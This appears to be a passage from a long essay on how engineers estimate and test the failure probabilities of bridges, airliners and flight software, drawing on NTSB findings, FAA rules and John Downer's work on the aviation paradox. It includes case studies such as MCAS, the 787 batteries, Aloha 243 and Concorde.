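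AF is the annual frequency of collapse, in effect the probability that a ship brings the bridge down in a given year. N is the number of ships that pass each year, PA is the probability that a ship goes off course, PG is the probability that a stray ship hits the pier, and PC is the probability that such a hit causes a collapse. PF adjusts for islands or barriers that could block the ship. Engineers calculate AF for each pier and kind of ship and add up the results. AASHTO accepts a total of up to 1 in 10,000 per year for bridges it classes as critical or essential, and 1 in 1,000 for others.

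After the collapse, investigators ran the formula for the Key Bridge with recent traffic. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) reported a result of 0.002921 collapses a year, or one in about 340 years, which is about 29 times the threshold for a critical bridge. The two piers beside the shipping channel accounted for 98% of it. Ocean-going ships passed between those piers 3,775 times in 2023, so the result amounts to one collapse in about 1.3 million passages. Nobody could have forecast the accident from that figure, but the NTSB concluded that an assessment would have shown the owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, that the bridge was over the threshold, and given it the information to look for ways to reduce the risk.

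The threshold for ship collisions is fairly tolerant. Over 75 years, 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to about 75 in 10,000, compared with a target of 2 in 10,000 for the strength of a girder. The first figure is for collapse of the whole bridge and the second is for overload of one member, and neither is a precise forecast. Still, a bridge that meets both standards could be far more likely to fall because of a ship than any one girder is to fail under traffic.

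Maryland had no duty to do the calculation. The FHWA requires new bridges on the National Highway System to meet the collision standard, but it can order assessments of older bridges only for how much traffic they can carry. The NTSB therefore looked for other bridges in the same position. It kept those built before 1996 that were tall enough for large ships, had piers in the water and had at least 100 ship passages a year. Of the 72 it found, four had a recent assessment. The other 68, with 30 owners in 19 states, had an unknown risk of collapse, which may turn out to be small. The list includes the Golden Gate Bridge and the replacement for the Sunshine Skyway, which was built a few years before the guide that the earlier bridge's collapse had prompted.

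The NTSB asked all 30 owners to do the calculation and to plan improvements if the result was above the threshold. It has since published their answers in *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses to Safety Recommendations H-25-3 and H-25-4*, with a note that it neither did nor checked the calculations.

### How often bridges fall

Famous bridge collapses are not typical. Wardhana and Hadipriono, in *Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (2003), studied 503 failures between 1989 and 2000. Floods and scour caused almost 53% of them, and the 1993 floods produced a peak in failures. Overloading and impacts from trucks, ships and trains caused another 20%. Other main causes included problems with design, construction, materials and maintenance. The failed bridges were 52.5 years old on average.

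According to KPBS's *Study Answers Question of Why Bridges Collapse* (2007), the sample included footbridges and floating bridges, and it counted damage that forced a bridge to close as well as outright collapse. It is probably still incomplete, since a national record may miss many small failures. Of 35 bridge failures that a Kentucky newspaper had covered, only one made the national news.

The United States had nearly 600,000 road bridges at the time, so about 42 recorded failures a year is roughly 0.7 per 10,000 bridges a year, or about 50 per 10,000 over 75 years. Cook, Barr and Halling (2015) used the same database and estimated a higher rate for collapses caused by water alone, 1.52 per 10,000 bridges a year. At that rate, floods and scour would cause more than 1% of bridges to collapse over 75 years.

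The notional probability for a girder's strength was 2 in 10,000 over the same period. It leaves out floods and ships, so a fairer comparison also leaves them out of the record. Without floods, scour, overloading and impacts, about 27% of Wardhana and Hadipriono's failures remain, or around 14 per 10,000 bridges over 75 years, still seven times the notional figure. But these include failures from poor maintenance and building accidents, a bridge has many members that can fail, and most of the failed bridges predate the calibrated code. The comparison therefore can't show that 2 in 10,000 is wrong for a girder, though it does show that a driver who took this number for the risk of a bridge falling would be badly misled.

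Cook and colleagues also concluded that changes in design codes and maintenance rules had not significantly reduced failure rates. This is surprising, given the rules introduced after famous collapses. The most likely explanation is that those rules dealt with rare causes of collapse, while water kept washing away ordinary bridges at a rate that Cook and colleagues found was unrelated to the bridges' age. Too few bridges fall to wind or buckling struts for a change in those collapses to show in a national average, so the rules may still have done what they were written to do.

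### Stretched designs and the thirty-year pattern

In his 1977 doctoral thesis, the British engineer Paul Sibly argued that some major bridge failures result from the success of earlier designs. After a new type of bridge works well, engineers make the next ones longer and more slender, trust their calculations more and reduce the safety margins. Eventually an effect that was harmless in the smaller bridges brings down a larger one. Sibly and his adviser, Alastair Walker, also noticed that these collapses came about 30 years apart. Discover lists their cases as the Dee Bridge in England (1847), the Tay (1879), Quebec (1907), Tacoma Narrows (1940) and the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne (1970).

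Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, asks whether this is coincidence. If the three middle collapses had fallen at random within the 123 years, the probability that every gap would be at least 28 years is (1 − 4 × 28/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400. But this calculation doesn't account for how the bridges were chosen. Sibly studied four types of large metal bridge that ended in dramatic collapses. He was mainly interested in failures that came from extending existing designs to new situations, as Henry Petroski, an engineer at Duke University who took up the idea, acknowledged in *American Scientist*. The list leaves out the Silver Bridge and the Ashtabula railway bridge in Ohio, whose collapse killed about 90 people in 1876, three years before the Tay. Adding either would break the pattern.

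The list also leaves out the successes. The George Washington Bridge opened in New York in 1931 with a span nearly twice the previous record, and it still stands. Finding out how dangerous stretching is would require counting all the stretched designs, including the ones that held.

Petroski forecast that a major cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from towers directly to the deck, would fail catastrophically around 2000, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*. No such collapse happened. In an article that AISC (2006) published, he suggested that London's Millennium Bridge might count instead. That bridge, a footbridge of a different type, swayed so much under walkers in June 2000 that its owners closed it within days, but it did not fall. He put the next major failure at around 2030. A year later, when Discover asked him about the Minneapolis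 bridge collapse, he replied that 2007 might still be in range for the failure due around 2000, which made the forecast hard to prove wrong.

The idea is more useful without the timetable. It fits the Tay, Quebec and Tacoma Narrows well, as expected, since Sibly and Walker derived it partly from them. It does not fit the Silver Bridge, where a crack grew for decades, or I-35W, where someone got a plate thickness wrong. The Key Bridge is different again, because the ships passing under it grew while the bridge stayed the same size. It had no record of surviving collisions with ships like the Dali, only with ships like the Blue Nagoya.

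## Tests, redundancy and failure probabilities in aircraft certification

Aircraft makers build many copies of one design, so unlike bridge engineers they can break a new one in testing. For each new airliner they usually build a complete airframe that will never fly, hold it in a steel frame and bend its wings upwards with hydraulic jacks. American and European rules require the structure to carry the greatest load expected in service without lasting deformation, and to hold 1.5 times that load, the ultimate load, for at least three seconds. The Oklahoma bridge girder had a similar margin of about 1.55, but nobody loaded it to check its strength.

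These tests turn up errors. In February 2006 the wing of the Airbus A380 broke less than 3% short of the ultimate load. Airbus strengthened the wing, and the European regulator accepted calculations based on the test data instead of a second test. In September 2019 the fuselage of Boeing's 777X tore open at about 99% of the final load. Both companies' calculations were very close but overestimated the strength of the structure.

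As with bridges, one heavy load does not reveal fatigue cracks, so manufacturers put a second airframe through simulated flights, pressurising the cabin and flexing the wings each time. Airbus ran an A380 airframe through 47,500 simulated flights, two and a half times the 19,000 it expected an aircraft to make. But within about four years of the first delivery, engineers found cracks in brackets inside the wings of aircraft in service. Airbus blamed its choice of alloy, stresses from assembly and the cold at cruising altitude, which the ground test did not reproduce.

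### Birds and the problem of relevance

The A380's brackets are an example of the problem of relevance, the difficulty of knowing whether a test resembles real use in every way that matters. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, illustrates it with the bird-strike test. Engineers fire freshly killed birds from a cannon into an engine running at full power. They avoid thawed birds, which have lost moisture. People in the industry still argue about which species to use, how many birds to fire, and how fast. No test can settle these questions, because they are about whether the test is a good one.

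On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving New York, lost almost all thrust in both engines and ditched in the Hudson River. Everyone survived. The geese were heavier than any bird in the engine's certification tests. The National Transportation Safety Board also found that the full-power bird test was less severe for the engine's core, the part that failed, than a bird strike during a climb. A fan at full speed throws more of the bird outwards, past the core where the fuel burns. The fan turns more slowly in a climb, so more of the bird enters the core. In 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, added a test at climb power.

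### One failure in a billion hours

The wing has a safety factor but no official failure probability. Hydraulics, electrical power, flight computers and other systems come under a separate rule, which the FAA rewrote in 2024. That rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. An accompanying FAA guide, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the numbers that engineers attach to the rule's verbal terms.

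| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Term | Guideline rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Crew may not cope, or a few people die | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

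A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition, however rare that failure is. The two parts of the catalogue are connected, because a broken control system can put extra load on the wings. In that case the rule requires a structural safety factor that depends on how probable the system failure is.

The limit of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, the world had about four accidents per million flying hours in the 1970s, from all causes. If systems caused a tenth of them, that made four per 10 million hours, and regulators set a target of less than one. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they then assumed that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could kill, and divided the target equally among them, which allows each condition one accident in a billion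 hours. If they had assumed 1,000 conditions, the requirement would be ten times stricter.

In the rule, "extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours flies 60 million hours in total. At a rate of one in a billion per flight hour, any particular catastrophic condition has about a 6% chance of occurring in that fleet. But if the type has 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, the expected number of occurrences is about six.

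The FAA treats the figures as aids to judgement. A design that meets them has "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" in its favour. The agency acknowledges that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and a result up to three times the limit can still pass as "on the order of" a billionth. It also leaves some failures out of the calculation, including the failure of some evacuation equipment, because an evacuation has too many possible causes for anyone to work out the probability. Like the 2 in 10,000 for a bridge girder, the billionth is most useful for comparing designs and rejecting weak ones.

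### Why testing cannot reach the figure

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn). If testers have seen no failure in n hours, they can ask how high λ could be before such a clean run would become a surprise. The usual convention is to stop at the rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

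e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

After n hours without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. The earlier self-driving car needed three million clean miles for the same reason. To support a rate of one in a billion per hour, a system needs three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. Flight tests of a new airliner take a few thousand hours, and 3,000 failure-free hours would support a rate of only one in a thousand per hour, a million times higher than one in a billion. Even a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would need 750 years to accumulate three billion hours.

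The calculation also favors the testers by assuming that the test hours resemble real flying in every way that matters and that the engineers do not change the design. If something fails and they repair the cause, the earlier hours no longer strictly apply to the new version.

### How redundancy closes the gap on paper

Redundancy means fitting extra parts that can do the work of a failed one. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the modern form to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a dependable computer from undependable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. Engineers soon noticed that redundancy also let them claim a reliability they could never measure, and Downer thinks this second benefit matters as much as the first.

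Take a system with two channels, either of which can do the job alone, and suppose that each channel fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) per hour. Testing can support that rate. It takes 300,000 clean hours, which 100 units can run up in about four months. If the two channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is ten times better than the rule demands. Testing the pair directly to that level would take 30 billion hours.

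As with the two sensors that fog could blind together, the result depends on independence. Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too. Those shared failures occur at a rate of

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

per hour. This is a thousand times the first answer and a hundred times the limit. Failures of this kind are common-cause failures, and they swamp everything else in the sum: making each channel's other faults vanish entirely would leave the total almost exactly where it was. For the pair to stay within a billionth, fewer than one failure in 10,000 may be shared. Engineers who wanted to demonstrate that by testing would have to run the two channels together and wait for a joint failure, and they would be back to three billion hours.

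Unnoticed failures also make the multiplication invalid. Squaring 10⁻⁵ assumes that both channels were working at the start of the hour. If the backup can fail unnoticed and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, there is on average a 0.5% chance that it has already failed when the main channel fails. The combined rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times the permitted rate. Downer mentions the rudder control of the Boeing 737, in which a second slide was idle most of the time. The FAA complained in 1995 that this slide could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one more failure from disaster. The FAA now requires manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where practical. Where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one could stay hidden, the chance that the hidden one is already present must not exceed 1 in 1,000.

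### Common causes

On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after it had glided down out of the cloud. A 747 can fly on one engine, so the industry had considered a quadruple failure practically impossible and trained pilots to treat signs of such a failure as an instrument fault. Downer gives several more examples. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket lost its guidance 39 seconds after launch, when a number in the software grew too large for the computer to handle. The computer shut down and handed over to an identical backup, which had already failed on the same number. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, the same mechanics serviced all three engines and left the same oil seals off each one.

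The DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in July 1989 had three separate hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces. Its tail engine burst, and the fragments cut all three. The aviation community had believed that any "knowledgeable, experienced person" would rule out a triple failure. The FAA's 2024 guide still uses those words in its standard for deciding which failures makers need not plan for. The guide does not allow makers to base that decision on a calculated probability, so it depends entirely on the judgement of people who may not have thought of the relevant case.

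Other parts of the guide are stricter. A set of failures counts as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent, and no single failure may be catastrophic. The maker must therefore prove independence before multiplying the failure probabilities. To make failures independent, makers put distance or shielding between channels, give them separate power supplies, and have different teams build them in different ways. These measures help, but how much separation is enough remains a matter of opinion. When Boeing certified the 747-400, American and European regulators interpreted identically worded rules on separating redundant wires differently, and Boeing ended up building two versions of the aircraft.

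Extra parts can also do harm, as Downer shows with an invented aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster, either from an explosion or from both engines stopping, is about 2.8%. With four, a total loss of power almost never happens, but there are twice as many engines that could explode, and the chance of disaster rises to 3.9%. Boeing has argued that its 777, which has much more reliable engines, was safer for having only two.

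### The 787's batteries

Airliners are still very safe, which Downer credits more to long experience with similar designs than to the calculations. Two well-documented cases show what can happen when an assessment has to rely on its assumptions.

The Boeing 787 was the first airliner to use large lithium-ion batteries as its main and auxiliary batteries. In its safety assessment, Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston. Nine days later a battery on another 787 began to smoke over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours at the time, so the observed rate was at least 200 times the predicted one. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that many hours would have been about 1 in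 20,000.

Each battery contained eight cells in one box. Boeing mistakenly assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would only make that cell vent smoke. Engineers had tested this by driving a nail into a cell, which produced smoke but no fire and left the neighbouring cells intact. In Boston, the overheating spread from cell to cell. The NTSB later criticised the test for not representing the battery as installed in the aircraft.

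Regulators grounded the 787 and let it fly again in April 2013, after Boeing had added insulation between the battery cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box with a vent to the outside. Nobody had established for certain what started the short circuits, so instead of relying on a better estimate of how often they happen, the repair kept a burning battery from endangering the aircraft. The NTSB also asked for guidance that would make manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions behind assessments of new technology, and the FAA says its 2024 rule addresses this recommendation.

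### MCAS and the pilots in the calculation

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because its engines, which were larger and further forward than on earlier 737s, changed how the controls felt at steep nose-up angles. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could act repeatedly after the pilots corrected it. During development, Boeing raised the limit on each movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

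Boeing's engineers considered the possibility that MCAS would act when it should not. They assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and stop it with a familiar procedure, so they classed the event in ordinary flight as major. A major condition may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours and is exempt from the ban on single failures, so the rules allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. If they had classed the event as catastrophic, the ban would have applied and a design with one sensor would have broken it.

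On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The same failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019 killed 157. In each case, the crew also had to deal with several misleading warnings at once from the same bad sensor. Boeing had checked its assumption about how pilots would respond in a simulator, but the check only moved the tail and did not reproduce those warnings. Boeing's analysis allowed about four seconds for a pilot to react. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

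MCAS may have misfired about as often as Boeing expected. It is known to have misfired three times in airline service, in the two crashes and on a flight by the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the first crash. That flight's crew managed to switch the system off. Judging by its size and age, the fleet had flown roughly a million hours. Three misfires in a million hours is within the allowance for a major condition. But two of the three killed everyone on board, and two catastrophes in a million hours is 2,000 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a correction the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life.

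In a 2020 law that followed the crashes, Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. In its 2024 guide, the FAA accordingly asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and have time to act on it. The FAA also states that estimating the probability of a crew error is not currently feasible. If the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, the analysis may assume that the pilots respond correctly, so a calculation that must show a probability of one in a billion can still leave out pilot error.

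### Software

MCAS did what its written requirements specified, so more careful programming would not have saved the two flights. DO-178C, the airborne software standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, deals with the programming. The FAA accepts it as a way of meeting its rules. It sorts software into levels according to the worst effect of a malfunction, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). Developers must satisfy 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. They have to write down the requirements, trace each piece of code to a requirement, review the work and keep records. For many objectives at the top level, someone other than the author must do the checking.

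At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program deploys something if condition A holds and either B or C holds. Running it once with the answer "yes" and once with "no" would exercise every line, but might not reveal that the programmer had forgotten C. Four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations are enough to meet the requirement here.

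This process does not produce a failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard gave no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because its writers did not trust the results of any method then available. IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, recommends statistical testing but states that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way. DO-178C allows mathematical proof in place of some tests.

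The classic argument for why testing cannot supply the missing number dates from 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, begin with an objection to the very idea of software reliability. A program does not wear out. It is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification from the day someone finishes it. But the outside world feeds it inputs in an unpredictable order, so its faults show up at unpredictable times, and it makes sense to talk of a probability p that it fails on any one input. If it handles K inputs an hour, the probability that it fails during a flight of t hours is

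1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

If a flight-control program handles ten inputs a second and may fail in only one in a billion ten-hour flights, its probability p of failing on any one input must be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. At that rate, the first failure would take about ten billion hours on average, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies side by side would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could shorten testing by fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, removing the first few faults had cut the failure probability per input from nearly 1 to less than 1 in 1,000. Extending that trend, they calculated that 23 faults would have to be removed before the program was good enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.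 Their estimates for the other five programs were tens or hundreds of thousands of years. All six estimates rest on the generous assumption that the trend would continue.

Faster testing helps only when a program's inputs arrive slowly. If each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, a program that makes one decision a day could in theory pass in just over a year, but flight controls must make decisions much more often.

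Engineers can still make software redundant by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and having the programs vote on the answer. With hardware, they can give physical reasons to expect independent failures, such as separate boxes and power supplies. Software failures come from mistakes in reasoning, though, and different people may find the same part of a problem hard. John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later experiments by others confirmed this.

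Those programs were much less reliable than flight software, and better programs might fail more independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that nobody could find out. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two versions fail together once in 10 million. Testers could run the system for a century and would probably never see a joint failure. They would conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate of about 3 in 10 billion per hour, when the true rate was over 300 times higher. Experiments can therefore disprove independence but cannot establish it at the level aviation needs. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

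Butler and Finelli saw only two options, and liked neither. The industry could lower the requirement to a failure rate that tests can demonstrate, or it could stop trying to establish the rate by experiment. Aviation has in effect taken the second option for software. The safety analysis of a flight computer includes a failure rate for the circuits, but only an assurance level for the program.

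## Service history and slow change in airliner design

No test programme could have shown how safe airliners would turn out to be. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 23 hull losses for the 737-600 to -900, which entered service in the late 1990s, and gives their rate as 0.16 per million flights. A hull loss is an aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair. These figures imply about 140 million flights, or very roughly 340 million hours at the jet average of about 2.4 hours per flight. The regulators' overall target for system failures, one catastrophe in 10 million hours, would have allowed about 34 in that time. Only 11 of the 23 hull losses were fatal, and those 11 include accidents in which every system worked.

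John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, says that the service record of most modern airliner types has confirmed the regulators' assessments of their reliability. He calls this the aviation paradox, because the limits of tests and redundancy calculations ought to make predictions based on them wrong. The aircraft ought to be unreliable too, because engineers cannot design out a fault they have not foreseen.

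The jets in Boeing's count have flown just under two billion hours in total since 1959. That is too few to support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour for a single system, but it is enough to support the total rate of one in 10 million. This still leaves a puzzle, because showing even the total rate by testing would take 30 million hours without a failure.

Downer argues that regulators rely on the service record of earlier aircraft rather than on the tests. They satisfy themselves that the changes in a new aircraft will do no harm, then assume that it will be about as reliable as its predecessors. He calls the process "actuarial more than it is predictive". A life insurer can similarly estimate how many 60-year-olds will die next year without understanding the diseases that kill them.

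### Predicting reliability and achieving it

The first part of Downer's account is service history, or a design's track record. Thousands of similar aircraft flying for decades run into combinations of weather, wear and bad workmanship that no one would think to test in a laboratory. Investigators then trace each failure to its cause, and engineers change the design. Downer calls this step "recursive practice", a term he borrows from the historian Edward Constant. Finally, manufacturers alter the next aircraft as little as they can, which Downer calls design stability. The lessons tend to be narrow, such as how metal cracks around a certain pattern of rivets in damp, salty air, and many become useless if the next aircraft has a different structure.

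Predicting reliability requires only service history and a stable design. An army can forecast how often its rifles will jam from how often they jammed before, even if nobody has improved them, as long as they are made and used in the same way. American forecasts of this kind became much less useful when the infantry took its rifles to humid Vietnam. Achieving high reliability also requires recursive practice, because a stable airliner design whose flaws nobody fixes will keep crashing at the same predictable rate.

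### What the Comet and Aloha 243 taught

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. In January 1954 one broke up over the Mediterranean, and investigators did not have enough evidence to explain why. Comets went back into service, and in April a second one broke up in the same way. This time the authorities halted Comet flights until salvage crews had raised wreckage and investigators had traced the breakups to cracks started by concentrated stress at the corners of square openings in the cabin. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

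De Havilland had repeatedly pressurised a fuselage section and found no such weakness. The usual explanation is that engineers had already overloaded the same section to prove its strength. The overload stretched the metal at the corners slightly, which made it more resistant to cracking than the metal in aircraft in passenger service.

The second case is a Boeing 737 that Aloha Airlines flew between the Hawaiian islands. On 28 April 1988, at 24,000 feet, an 18-foot length of the cabin's skin tore away, leaving passengers strapped into their seats in the open air. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, died. The pilots landed the aircraft on Maui.

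Boeing had expected that the skin might tear. Metal straps divided it into panels ten inches square, so that a spreading crack would turn aside at a strap and a small flap would open and let the air out. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how Boeing tested the design. Engineers thought the worst tear would come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the design life, and saw no major cracks.

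The test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. Boeing had built the Aloha aircraft in 1969, and the airline had flown it in warm sea air. Its skin joints also had a manufacturing flaw. Workers at the time bonded overlapping sheets of skin with a refrigerated epoxy tape, and if they applied it too cold, water condensed on it and spoiled the bond. On this aircraft salt water got between the sheets, corroded them and forced them apart, which put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks started at neighbouring rivet holes along a row. Engineers knew such cracks occurred, but believed each would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find it long before it reached 40 inches. They had not expected a whole row to link up at once, and the resulting crack was too long for the straps to contain.

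After the accident, the industry relied less on the idea that a structure is sound for a fixed number of flights and more on damage tolerance, which assumes that cracks are present and times inspections to catch them before they become dangerous. Downer wrote in 2010 that there had been no other accident like it.

Downer classes Aloha 243 as an "epistemic accident", one caused by a false belief that engineers had good reasons to hold. His later book, *Rational Accidents* (2024), develops the idea. Such accidents are likely to recur because every aircraft of the type has the same hidden flaw, so investigating them is especially valuable. If the Aloha aircraft had vanished into the Pacific, he thinks, others would have failed in the same way. The history of the first Comet suggests that he is right.

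Downer also holds that nobody could have foreseen the Aloha accident, which is harder to accept. The industry already knew that a bonding flaw made the skin of some early 737s crack, and the NTSB blamed the airline's "deficient" maintenance, though Aloha protested that it had followed the rules. The surprise was how the cracks joined up, but a more suspicious inspector might still have grounded that aircraft.

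In both cases people learned by losing an aircraft and then fixing the rest. According to the no-retries argument, people could not learn this way with a very capable AI.

### Investigations and near misses

Learning from service depends on finding out why each aircraft crashed. Teams sometimes spend years searching the ocean floor for one piece of evidence. Boeing collects these lessons in a volume, *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers consult when they begin planning a new airliner.

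Governments are responsible for investigating accidents on their territory, but IATA (2026), the airlines' trade body, found that they had completed only 63% of the reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 in line with their treaty obligations. The figure was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States and 19% in Africa, which also has the highest accident rate of any region. Some governments never publish their reports, and some published reports contain no clear recommendations.

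As crashes become rarer, there is less to learn from them, so airlines study close calls, in which only luck prevented an accident. Carl Macrae spent time with safety investigators at five large airlines and two safety agencies in Britain and Australia for his book *Close Calls*, which Downer reviewed in 2017. Some close calls are obvious. In 1989 the pilot of a Boeing 747 misjudged a landing in fog near Heathrow and cleared a hotel by a few feet. But a controller who almost mistakes one flight's call sign for another may come just as close to a disaster without noticing. Investigators learn of such cases only if staff report their own slips, so the industry has rules meant to make reporting easier in a workplace that is sensitive about misconduct. They then have to judge which of many small irregularities could have killed someone, without a crash to prove it. Macrae describes investigators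 of close calls as mining a "less pure seam" than those who study disasters.

### Accident rates in 2025

In 1929 commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, Downer works out, there would now be more than 7,000 a year. IATA counted eight in 2025, among 38.7 million flights. Over the five years to 2025 there was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Counting the far more common accidents that kill nobody, such as a tail scraping the runway, there were 51 in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. (The industry divides by flights because, according to Boeing's *2003 Statistical Summary* (2004), accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with hours flown.)

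Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights for the same year, or 0.09 per million, compared with 0.21 by IATA's count. Part of the difference is that Airbus covers only jets, while half of IATA's eight fatal accidents involved propeller aircraft. The rest comes from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 that lost engine thrust shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. Airbus leaves out accidents that investigators have not yet classified, and this one was still unclassified when it published its figures in February 2026. Boeing left the crash out on similar grounds, so its table still shows no hull losses for the 787.

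Each of these rates depends on a few events, so a single year is weak evidence. IATA counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, twice the five-year average, and 241 of them were on the Air India flight.

### Concorde

Downer's main evidence for design stability is Concorde, an airliner that lacked it. Concorde cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice as fast as any airliner flying today, and nearly everything unusual about it followed from that speed. It needed a new wing shape, which made it land at a steep angle. The steep landing in turn required unorthodox landing gear and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Friction with the air heated the skin, so the designers chose special alloys. The aircraft also had to fly much higher than others, which changed the demands on cabin pressurisation. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003.

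In July 2000 an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris hit an 18-inch strip of titanium on the runway, which led to a chain of failures, a fire and 113 deaths, according to Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture*. Downer adds that housing Concorde's engines in pairs, which the rules forbid in other jetliners, contributed to the accident. Regulators withdrew the aircraft's certificate and grounded the fleet for more than a year.

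Concorde had one loss in 50,000 flights, or 20 per million. Downer notes that the Boeing 737 made about 232 million flights over the same period. He concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners and that regulators were wrong about its safety.

The figure of 232 million 737 flights by 2003 is too high. Boeing's hull losses and loss rates imply that the models before the 737-600 made about 136 million flights up to 2025. The newer models would therefore have had to make the other 96 million in about six years, which is two thirds of all the flights they had made by 2025. The true number is probably well under 150 million. The correction doesn't weaken the comparison with Concorde, since either figure is enormous. The comparison's weakness is that Concorde's accident rate is very uncertain, because it is based on a single accident.

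To see how uncertain, let m be the number of losses that one would expect in 50,000 flights. If m were tiny, even one loss would be surprising. A 95% interval conventionally begins at the value of m that gives a 2.5% chance of one loss or more:

1 − e^(−m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 0.025

If m were large, it would be surprising to see so few losses. The interval ends where the chance of one loss or none falls to 2.5%:

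e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 5.6

Dividing both values by 50,000 flights gives a range from about 0.5 to about 110 losses per million flights.

The 737 models before the 737-600 had 72 fatal hull losses in 136 million flights, or 0.53 per million. Concorde may have been anywhere from about as safe as they were, which is only just compatible with its record, to 200 times as dangerous. It compares better with aircraft nearer its own age. Boeing groups Concorde with other retired types, including the Comet, the DC-8 and the Trident, and their combined rate is 3.04 fatal hull losses per million flights. A fleet with that rate would have about a 14% chance of at least one fatal loss in 50,000 flights.

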